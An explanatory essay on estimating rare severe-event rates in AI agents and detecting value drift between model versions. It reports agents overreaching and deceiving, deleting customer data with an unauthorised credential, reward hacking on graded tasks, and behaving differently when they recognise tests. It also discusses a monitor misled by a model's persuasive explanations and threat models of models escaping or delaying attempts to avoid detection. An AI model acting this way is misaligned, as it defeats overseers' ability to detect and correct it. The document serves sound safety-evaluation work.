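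One way to measure recall is to plant transcripts of known severe events among the real ones and see how many the checks find. If they find 45 out of 50, the estimate is 90%, but the true figure could easily be as low as 80%. Using the lower number is prudent, and for 30,000 clean episodes it raises the upper limit on the rate of severe events from 1 in 10,000 to 1.25 in 10,000. A person should also confirm whatever the checks flag, because a checker that wrongly flags one transcript in 1,000 will produce a thousand false alarms per million.

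Recall depends on whether the search covers the right episodes and whether it detects the events in them. Anthropic's July search did not cover all the right episodes. In the transcripts it did cover, the wider search found no new incidents, so the July search had found all three known incidents there. This is encouraging but weak evidence of reliable detection, because a search that detects only 37% of events would still find all three 5% of the time. Both searches also relied on AI models to read transcripts, so they may have missed the same kinds of event.

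A count of zero is hard to interpret without the number of evaluations scanned and the scan's recall. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It gave neither figure, so readers cannot calculate an upper limit on the rate of such hacking.

Recall can also change from one model version to the next. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on transcripts of the incidents. The monitor flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's, because it accepted Mythos 5's written claim that the systems were simulated. When the researchers hid Mythos 5's reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about 50% of that model's actions too. Suppose an update doubles the number of severe events but makes the model's explanations so persuasive that recall falls from 80% to 20%. The operator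 would find half as many events as before and conclude that the system had improved. The planted transcripts should therefore include some written in the new version's style, and the operator should measure recall again after any large update.

### Severity and near misses

A single count gives every severe event the same weight and leaves out near misses. One way to record more is to score each event, as METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* does for 44 incidents in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Its two scales are overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception, which is what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions.

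Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stayed within the bounds of its task. Higher up, it got past routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resisted an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. An AI grader then ranks the incidents within each tier. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

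The collection doesn't show how often such incidents occur. METR chose 18 of them because they looked interesting, from more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it had judged to be cheating. Another 21 came from recent Anthropic system cards, the reports the company publishes with its models. That number probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes as well as how its models behave. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed much worse incidents or not reported them. An operator could get a rate for each tier by applying the scales to a random sample of its own episodes.

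METR's tiers measure how hard an agent would be to control, not how much damage it did, so the operator needs to record harm separately. The record should include what the agent did, what harm would have followed if nothing had intervened, what harm did follow, and why the two differed. The PocketOS deletion would rank high for potential harm but much lower for lasting harm, because Railway was able to restore the data.

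Recording only the actual harm would make a model that avoided harm by luck look safer than it is. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic reran the model many times from that point, it stopped in only about 5% of the reruns.

A near miss is an episode in which a severe event was attempted or almost happened but did no lasting harm. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests, it found that models had exploited various faults in the setup of their test environments without compromising any outside system. If the operator has defined unauthorised access as a severe event, these episodes count as near misses. Near misses may be far more common than severe events and therefore much easier to count, but their frequency doesn't show whether they predict severe events.

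The operator should count completed and blocked events separately but also look at their sum. Suppose version A deletes customer data 4 times in a million test episodes. The operator then adds a check that blocks most deletions. Version B attempts 12 deletions in the next million episodes, and the check blocks 11 of them. Severe events have fallen from 4 to 1, so customers are probably safer. But attempts have tripled, which suggests that the model has become more prone to deleting data and that only the check is keeping the number of deletions down.

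## Estimating severe-event rates too low to observe

Some severe events are so rare that no practical test would contain even a blocked attempt. An operator who needs to estimate a rate below 1 in 10 billion therefore has to do so indirectly. The four main ways to do this produce different kinds of results.

| Approach | What the operator does | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Tail fitting | Measures how close the model comes to the event on each test input, then extrapolates from the closest | A forecast of how dangerous the worst inputs will be in a much larger sample |
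| Importance sampling | Tests mostly where failures are likely, then corrects for having done so | A rate |
| Activation extrapolation | Models the network's internal activity and calculates how often it would lead to the event | A rate, without any example of the event |
| Adversarial search | Hunts for inputs that cause the event | Examples of failures, and the time it took to find them |

### Elicitation probability

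The elicitation probability of an input is the probability that a single response sampled from the model shows a specified behaviour. For the assistant that manages customer records, it might be the chance that a request to tidy up old accounts ends in an irreversible deletion. That chance could be one in 10,000 for one wording and one in a billion for another, but a single run of each would almost certainly show no deletion and so would not reveal the difference.

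The severe-event rate is the average elicitation probability over inputs from ordinary use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast three related quantities for a deployment of n inputs with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

- **Worst-query risk** is the largest of the probabilities, max(p₁, …, pₙ).
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of inputs whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, τ.
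- **Aggregate risk** is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), the chance that at least one of n answers shows the behaviour if the model answers each input once.

Aggregate risk is the most useful of these for severe events, and it can be high even if no single input is very dangerous.

The computation needed to measure an elicitation probability depends on the method. Jones and colleagues mostly used a language model's next-token probabilities, which give the chance of one exact harmful answer in a single pass. This method misses the same answer worded differently. Sampling many answers and counting the harmful ones is more realistic, but measuring a probability of one in a million that way would take millions of samples for each input.

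### The straight-line fit

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p, and any score, however high, converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. If S is the fraction of inputs that score above ψ, their method assumes that among the highest scores

log S = aψ + b

where a and b are constants. They estimate the constants by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score that one input in n will exceed, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ.

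The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. For a wide range of distributions, those values follow one of three patterns, including the Gumbel distribution, whose tail is straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues argue that the Gumbel pattern is the likely one by analogy with other regularities in language models, but their main evidence is that the forecasts often work.

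Suppose one input in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^-6 and one in 1,000 has at least 10^-4. For simplicity, the line in this example goes through these two points instead of ten.

| Share of inputs | Elicitation probability | −ln p | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 10^-6 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 10^-4 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 |
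| Top 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 |

Each tenfold step adds about 0.41 to the score, which multiplies the exponent of p by two-thirds. Over three steps, the exponent goes from −6 to −4, then −2.67, then −1.78, which makes p about 1.7%.

The same line gives very different estimates for the three risks. In a deployment of 100,000 inputs, the worst-query risk is about 1.7%, but the aggregate risk is about 12%, because the risks from many moderately dangerous inputs add up. Only about 1 in 2.4 billion inputs produces the behaviour more than half the time.

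The line also implies a severe-event rate of about 1.3 in a million. More than 90% of that rate comes from inputs rarer than 1 in 1,000, so an operator who has tested 1,000 inputs relies almost entirely on the extrapolation.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological subjects. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each subject. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results on 10,000 to 90,000 others.

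Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of misuse cases. For worst-query risk, 72% of forecasts across the full range of settings were that close. The average error for worst-query risk was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts must have been far off.

They compared the line with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the highest ten. The baseline underestimated worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a system look safer than it is. The gap was wider for behaviour frequency, where the line was typically wrong by a factor of about 6 and the baseline by a factor of several thousand.

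A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key piece of harmful information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would produce that information more than half the time. The method also worked fairly well when the researchers varied an assistant's standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The researchers caution that answers to such questions may not match what a model does in practice.

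None of these tests extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. An operator who scores a million inputs and wants to know about 10 billion has to extrapolate by a factor of 10,000.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) gave 11 language models real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that each reply would begin with an offensive word. The method's forecast of the highest probability was too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example with the smallest Qwen3 model, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

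They divide the error into three parts. The first is noise, which makes the line slightly different in each sample even when the tail is perfectly straight. The second is curvature, which makes the forecast too low if scores climb faster than the line and too high if they climb more slowly. The third comes from a rare and dangerous kind of input that occurs in real use but happens to be missing from the test, and it always makes the forecast too low.

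### Importance sampling

Importance sampling tests the system more often on inputs where it is likely to fail, then gives each failure less weight to correct for the oversampling. If an input x has probability p(x) in ordinary use and q(x) in the test, a failure on it counts as p(x)/q(x) failures.

Suppose one request in 100,000 asks the records assistant to merge duplicate accounts, and the operator suspects these requests cause deletions. The operator runs 1,000 test episodes, half of them merge requests, and 100 of the merge requests end in a deletion. Merge requests are 50,000 times as common in the test as in real use, so each deletion counts as 1/50,000 of a deletion. The estimated rate is (100 × 1/50,000) / 1,000, or 2 in a million. Ordinary sampling would need more than 50 million episodes to be as precise.

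The accuracy of this estimate depends on the operator's guess about which requests cause failures. Suppose some other kind of request also causes deletions, at a rate of 1 in 100,000 episodes. The true rate would then be six times the estimate, but the 500 ordinary episodes in the test would almost certainly include none of these deletions.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn where failures are likely. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did this using the failures of earlier, less reliable versions of an agent. One of their agents, which controlled a simulated humanoid body, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Its earlier versions fell far more often, so the researchers trained a network on those falls to predict how likely a fall was from each starting position.

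When the researchers tested the starting positions predicted to be most dangerous, they found a fall after a median of 33 episodes, 3,100 times faster than with random testing. For a simulated car, the search was 198 times faster. To estimate a failure rate, they instead kept each random starting position with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, then weighted the failures to correct for this selection. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier but do not bias it, as long as every position that can cause a failure has a predicted risk above zero.

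The approach suits an operator with a long series of versions, but it assumes that the versions all fail in related ways. Value drift could make that assumption false by causing a new version to misbehave for a reason that no earlier version had.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that almost always solve certain maths problems. A small set of inputs causes a disproportionate share of the errors, and the method gradually learns to sample from that set.

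Another approach is to change the model instead of the inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* makes an unsafe copy of a model by adjusting its internal activity, samples answers from the copy, and weights each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 are enough to measure a probability of around one in 10,000. The method could supply the elicitation probabilities for a tail fit. But it requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single answers from models that do not reason before replying. Applying it to an agent that takes hundreds of steps would be harder.

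### Extrapolating from internal activations

Importance sampling returns zero if it never finds a failure. The Alignment Research Center wants methods that can estimate the failure rate without observing a failure. For example, a catastrophic action might require 20 internal features to be active at once, each of which is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance of all 20 being active together is 10^-40.

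In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared the two approaches on small models with one, two or four layers. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token on a random input. They found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs, picked tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, and then allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

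The main activation method records the network's final internal state on each input and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and counts how many would produce the token. Both importance-sampling methods tested were more accurate. The activation method did better than fitting a bell curve to the model's outputs, an approach that was barely better than guessing a constant.

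Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation methods because some failures are practically impossible to find by searching. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, but that code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, judged importance sampling less favourably on the same problem. For the rarest tokens, it often found no examples and estimated the probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an operator would not have. The older activation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, because it treated uncorrelated parts as independent, which they are not necessarily.

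Parulekar and Liu's own method keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the token, generates more states like them, and repeats. If it keeps one state in ten at each stage, it can reach a one-in-a-million event in six stages without estimating any probability below one in ten. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, this method beat the best earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the other model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older activation method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

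An operator deciding whether to release a system may well prefer a method that tends to overestimate severe-event rates. For tracking drift, consistency probably matters more, because an error that is the same for both versions of the system cancels out when they are compared.

These models are tiny compared with commercial ones, and the events are single tokens, which an operator could block. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied a different form of the staged approach to 12 models, including larger ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using only prompts and replies. With as few as 200 runs, the researchers estimated how often a model would produce an extremely long reply. But a formula generated the prompts, and the researchers stress that the results are reference measures, not rates in real use. An operator could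 still compare versions of a model on the same artificial prompts.

### Adversarial search

Ziegler and colleagues tested how much harder it is to find failures after adversarial training, which means searching for failures and training on them. They used a classifier that blocked story continuations in which someone got hurt, and they treated a missed injury as a stand-in for a catastrophe. Contractors tried to write injuries the classifier would miss.

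| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure, with a tool that suggests changes | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary test stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The search shows a clear improvement, but two misses are too few to show whether the failure rate in ordinary stories halved, doubled or stayed the same. Ziegler and colleagues used search time as a substitute for the failure rate because very low rates are hard to measure.

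However, search time depends on who is searching, what tools they have and how much they have learned, so it can't be read as a failure rate. The tool alone cut the time by more than a third without any change to the classifier. An operator who compares versions by search time should assign searchers to versions at random and not tell them which one they are attacking, as Ziegler and colleagues did.

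To estimate a rate from a search, the operator needs to know how likely the search was to produce each input and how common that input is in ordinary use. Wu and Hilton point out that any method of attack can be used for importance sampling if both probabilities are available. Both are usually available for an automated search that draws inputs from a known distribution, but nobody can calculate how likely a contractor was to think of a particular sentence.

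### A shift in the tail as an early warning

An operator could refit the line for each version and treat a shift as an early warning of drift. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability during deployment and forecasting how much longer the system can run at low risk. But none of these papers compares fitted lines across successive updates, so using a shift to detect value drift is an inference that still needs testing.

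1. Choose one severe event and a fixed set of at least 1,000 inputs from ordinary use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability of every input for the baseline version.
3. Fit the line to the highest scores.
4. After an update, repeat the measurement on the same inputs with the same tools, permissions and sampling settings.
5. Compare the highest scores themselves, then the slopes of the lines, and finally the forecasts.

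The table shows two ways the baseline from the earlier example could change.

| | Baseline | All high scores rise equally | Only the most extreme scores rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,150 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Forecast for top 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | 3.3% | 18% |
| Implied severe events per million episodes | 1.3 | 3.7 | 15 |

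The last column is the most worrying, although the top 1 in 100 has not changed. Counting severe events would probably miss the increase, since 10,000 episodes at this rate would contain none 86% of the time.

The forecasts are also very noisy. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, fitting the ten highest of 1,000 scores would typically give a forecast between about 0.1% and 10% when the true value is 1.7%. If the operator tested each version on different inputs, the forecast would have to rise from 1.7% to over 40% to stand out clearly from the noise.

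The measured scores are much more stable than the forecast, so the operator should look at them first. For the top 1 in 100, a rise from 1 in 1,000,000 to about 1 in 125,000 would be enough to stand out. Using the same inputs for both versions should also remove some noise, and refitting both lines on random halves of the inputs gives a rough idea of how much is left.

Fitting more than ten scores reduces the noise but includes less extreme inputs, whose scores may not follow the line. Schwarzer and Niekum used the top 50 of 250 scores in one experiment for this reason.

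A shift may reflect greater competence rather than a change in values, so the operator should read some of the highest-scoring episodes before interpreting it.

The score can also miss the behaviour altogether. In another of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, models had to keep a password secret, and the score was the probability that the reply would begin with it. The researchers also sampled 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. The model revealed the password in 388 of them, but in 170 of those it did so only later in the reply. An update that made the model reveal the password later would lower the score even if the model still revealed it just as often.

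### Test inputs that differ from real use

All the rate estimates depend on knowing what people will ask the system to do. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested how well past use predicts future behaviour. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply, and had a new model write a replacement. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in the new replies and compared these rates with those after release.

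The estimates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. Where a rate changed by at least half, the estimates got the direction of change right 84% of the time. The worst estimate for GPT-5.4 was for using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Most of the large errors came from differences between the test software and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. An operator tracking drift could therefore mistake a small change in the test setup between two versions for a large change in the model.

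Agents are harder to test realistically because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the responses of an agent's tools. Another model, given a real run and an imitated one and asked to pick the real one, chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the imitating model had access to past tool responses, the original code and read-only versions of outside services.

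Even with perfectly realistic inputs, some failures would still be too rare to observe, so an operator would need one of the methods above to estimate their rates.

### Tails that are not smooth

Extrapolation works only if the rarest inputs are more extreme versions of the ones in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum designed their password experiment to violate this condition. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that an algorithm had optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, so the line fitted to the test results described only the milder prompts.

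Small changes in wording can greatly raise the chance of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a separate model reworded 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request, the most dangerous rewording raised Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. An operator should therefore test several wordings of each input.

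The same paper forecasts the risk on unseen requests quite accurately, but the forecasting task was easier than it sounds. The researchers randomly assigned 30% of the rewordings to the test and 70% to the simulated deployment, so the deployment was only a little more than twice as large as the test and probably included other wordings of the same requests.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its tail is easier to forecast. In the password experiment, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely. They warn that a model trained on a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer. An operator who trains on one score should therefore track drift with a different one.

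### Models that recognise a test

A model might behave well only because it recognises that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. When it wrote new replies to real conversations, the share labelled as tests was much closer to 5.38%.

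A model that can recognise a test may not behave differently in one. But if it does, all its elicitation probabilities in the test could be low and the fitted line perfectly straight, so the fit would not reveal the problem. Importance sampling would also fail if the model recognised the dangerous inputs as artificial and behaved differently.

The Alignment Research Center argues that even a deceptive model will sometimes mistake a test for real use, so its probability of causing a catastrophe in testing would be higher than a harmless model's, though perhaps far too low to find by sampling. This is one of the main reasons the Center wants to estimate such probabilities from a model's internal activity. In its experiments so far, that method has not outperformed importance sampling.

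An update can also make a model better at recognising tests, and the fitted line may then fall while behaviour in real use stays the same or gets worse. The operator should therefore measure how often each version tells test inputs from real ones, and should not treat a lower line as an improvement if that rate has risen.

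## Whether a change in the average warns of a change in rare behaviour

Estimating a very low severe-event rate takes a lot of testing, gives an uncertain result, or both, while estimating a mean score takes only a few thousand graded episodes. If the two always moved together, an operator could track the mean and infer changes in the severe-event rate from it. For example, suppose an update makes every kind of fault 50% more common. Minor faults rise from 4% to 6% of episodes, which the operator can detect with about 1,860 episodes from each version. Severe events rise from 1 to 1.5 per million episodes, and detecting that increase by counting them would take about 78 million episodes from each version.

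A change in average behaviour might warn of a change in rare behaviour for two reasons. Minor and severe failures may come from the same disposition, such as carelessness or disregard for instructions, and minor failures may come first. Safety managers in industry have relied on this idea of early warning since the 1930s.

### Heinrich's accident triangle

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich estimated that for every accident causing a major injury, 29 similar accidents caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accidents reported by 297 companies and found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for every serious injury.

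The ratio of minor injuries to deaths doesn't imply that reducing the accidents at the bottom of the triangle will reduce those at the top in proportion, though many managers concluded that it did. Suppose slips at a plant cause 300 minor injuries a year and no deaths, while gas leaks cause 10 minor injuries and one death. The ratio is 310 to 1. If the company lays better flooring and halves the number of slips, minor injuries fall by 48%, but the risk of dying in a gas leak doesn't change.

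Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, called this inference a myth in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). Nobody can check the original ratio, because Heinrich's research files are not available. Manuele also cites American insurance data from 1999 to 2003, when the frequency of the smallest workplace injury claims fell by about a third, while the frequency of claims above $50,000 fell by only about 7%.

Heinrich was describing accidents of the same kind, which is a narrower claim than the one his critics attack. A hundred harmless falls from ladders are good evidence that someone will eventually be badly hurt falling from a ladder, but poor evidence about gas leaks. It therefore helps an operator to know which faults share a cause.

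### The Texas City refinery explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without draining any. The tower overfilled, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the resulting vapour cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

*Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report by the US Chemical Safety Board, found that managers had tried to improve safety in the year before the explosion but had concentrated on personal safety, such as preventing falls and cuts. As the injury figures improved, executives thought that safety was improving. Meanwhile, process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials under control inside the equipment, was getting worse.

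BP also set up an independent panel, chaired by the former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine its five American refineries. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (2007) found that BP had mainly used injury rates to measure process safety and had wrongly taken improvement in those rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable. A broken level gauge on a tower does not cause people to trip, so a company can neglect its gauges for years without affecting the injury rate.

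The Chemical Safety Board found that the same vent stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents, and that the liquid level in the tower had run high during most start-ups. BP had not investigated these events. They were near misses with the same mechanism as the explosion, and would have been a much better warning of it than the number of minor injuries.

For the assistant that manages customer records, misfiled notes are like the sprained ankles. A closer equivalent to the vapour releases would be the agent using a credential that nobody gave it for the task, as the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did. Most such episodes probably do no harm, so an operator could collect a reasonable number of them. The operator would still need to test whether they predict deletions, because shared mechanisms are easier to recognise after an accident than before one.

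### One disposition or several

To model a single disposition mathematically, suppose a system's caution varies between episodes along a bell curve. The system commits a minor fault when its caution falls below one threshold, which happens in 4% of episodes, and a severe one when it falls below a much lower threshold, which happens in one episode in a million. If an update shifts the whole curve enough to raise minor faults to 6%, the severe-event rate rises to about 2.6 in a million. Minor faults become 50% more common, while severe events more than double, because shifting a bell curve changes its tail by a larger factor than its middle.

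If AI systems worked like this, the mean score would be an excellent early warning. But the model only holds if both kinds of fault depend on the same quantity, and at Texas City they didn't.

Some experiments suggest that a language model has something like a general disposition. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes work from 2025 by Owain Evans and colleagues, who trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code. The model then behaved badly in many other ways. It suggested that a bored user try taking random expired medicines and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Some of the same researchers also trained a model to use nineteenth-century names for birds, after which it began to express nineteenth-century views about women. If narrow training can change behaviour this broadly, an operator might notice the change almost anywhere,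 including in tests of ordinary behaviour that are easy to run.

In an August 2026 experiment at Anthropic, Qi and colleagues got almost the opposite result. They trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which were impossible or badly made and so rewarded cheating. The resulting model, Hacker Opus, cheated readily on tasks that it expected someone to grade. On alignment tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than ordinary Opus. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and refused to escape to the open internet. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, they could get it to do such things.

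An operator who averaged Hacker Opus's behaviour over ordinary conversations would have found nothing wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, in the same experiment, Hacker Opus cheated significantly less on a set of impossible coding tasks when the researchers presented them as a test for cheating. This wording had made little difference before the model was trained to cheat. Researchers who relied on a test presented this way would therefore have underestimated how much the training had changed the model.

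Both experiments used deliberately bad training, so neither shows how far a change spreads after a normal update. They suggest that a change sometimes spreads widely and sometimes appears only when a trigger is present, and that nobody can yet predict which will happen. A worse average is therefore a good reason to look for severe behaviour, but an unchanged average is only weak evidence that severe behaviour hasn't changed.

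### Pervasive and context-dependent misalignment

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes a similar distinction central to its argument that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model, Model 2.

Anthropic treats misalignment as a property of a particular computation that a model performs in a given context. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). Honest mistakes are not misalignment under this definition, so an operator worried about deleted records has to count them separately, because a careless deletion harms the customer as much as a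 malicious one.

- **Pervasive misalignment** occurs on a broad range of inputs, though not necessarily all of them, so one would expect training or testing to reveal it.
- **Context-dependent misalignment** occurs only under conditions narrow enough that training and testing could plausibly miss it.

Suppose a model lies in 5% of its episodes. A sample of 100 episodes would contain at least one lie 99.4% of the time, and the mean score would clearly fall. Now suppose the model lies only when it is preparing another model's training data, which it does in one episode in 10,000, and that it lies in 5% of those episodes. It then lies in one episode in 200,000 on average, and no practical sample of ordinary use would show a change in the mean.

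Anthropic divides the risk into three parts. For each part, it multiplies the probability of the misalignment, the harm expected from it, and the fraction of that harm that nobody would prevent. It describes these factors qualitatively.

| Type of misalignment | Likelihood | Expected harm | Fraction not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No claim | Somewhat low |
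| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | No separate claim | Low, allowing for its likelihood | Low |

The argument about pervasive misalignment is stronger than the one about context-dependent misalignment. Earlier Claude models had similar training and showed no pervasive misalignment, and someone would probably have noticed a severe fault that appeared on a broad range of inputs. Anthropic is less confident in its parallel arguments about context-dependent misalignment, and it lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

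Mowshowitz accepts that pervasive misalignment would probably be noticed, but doubts that the distinction between pervasive and narrow misalignment offers much comfort. The bad behaviour could be set off when the model is confident that nobody is testing it, or when it has a lot to gain. Either condition would be rare in tests but might be common in important work. This seems right, and the word "narrow" can therefore mislead, because a condition that covers a small share of what people ask a model to do can still cover most of the occasions on which the model could do irreversible harm.

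People disagree about how much of the danger comes from systems that nearly always behave well. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) is about 90% confident that today's systems strike a reasonable balance between what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs, and thinks this will probably remain true of early superintelligences. Even if it does, RohanS puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from misalignment above 10%, because of how the systems would behave on the few remaining inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed in the same exchange. He thinks most of the risk comes from systems that consistently have large-scale unintended goals, but that systems which only rarely have such goals make that outcome considerably more likely. If he is right, averages would show more of the danger directly, but evaluators would still need to watch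 the rare cases for what they might lead to.

### Why reversible harm should give a warning

Even if the average does not move, a dangerous change might show itself through repeated attempts. Anthropic argues this for threats that people could reverse, when they arise from use inside the company and come from known or context-dependent misalignment. The argument has four steps:

1. A model that tries to cause catastrophic harm of this kind will probably have to try many times.
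2. Many of the attempts will happen where Anthropic is looking.
3. Anthropic will probably notice at least one of them.
4. Having noticed one, it will probably manage to prevent the harm.

Repetition makes bad behaviour easier to detect. If a harm needs 50 bad actions and each has an independent 10% chance of being noticed, the chance that all 50 go unnoticed is only about 0.5%. The low-stakes test relies on similar reasoning.

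The weak point is the assumption that each attempt has an independent chance of being caught. If there is a 20% chance that the checks cannot detect this type of action at all, the chance of missing every attempt is at least 20%, however many the model makes. Mowshowitz adds that the attempts might not stand out from misbehaviour that staff already see and tolerate, and points out that Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only when it went back to look for them. Noticing an attempt also helps little unless someone recognises what it is part of.

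Irreversible harm needs a separate argument because a single successful attempt may be enough to cause it. Anthropic thinks the most likely routes to such harm are a model copying itself out of the company and operating on its own, and a model running undetected for a long time on Anthropic's computers. It argues that people would probably stop either before it led to catastrophe. Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing for a model that has already escaped, and sees no reason to assume the consequences would be mild.

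Earlier failed attempts can still give a warning, but only if the model fails often enough. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and people notice a failed attempt with probability d and then put a stop to the behaviour. If the model keeps trying until one of these things happens, the chance that it succeeds first is

s / (s + (1 − s)d)

| Chance that an attempt succeeds (s) | Success comes first if people notice 10% of failures | Success comes first if people notice 50% of failures |
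|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9% | 2% |
| 10% | 53% | 18% |
| 50% | 91% | 67% |

People will almost certainly notice a clumsy model's failed attempts at harm before one succeeds, but a capable model may well succeed before they notice any, even if they are just as good at spotting failures. Early warning of irreversible harm therefore gets weaker as models improve, and an update that adds abilities can remove the warning without changing the model's values.

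A capable model might also choose not to make early attempts. Mowshowitz expects models that understand the consequences of being caught to hold back until an action seems worth the risk, perhaps long after they become able to carry it out. People behave like this when they have only one chance. If models did too, the small incidents that make up the lower layers of Heinrich's triangle would not occur before the large one.

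### METR's review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, the independent evaluator. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

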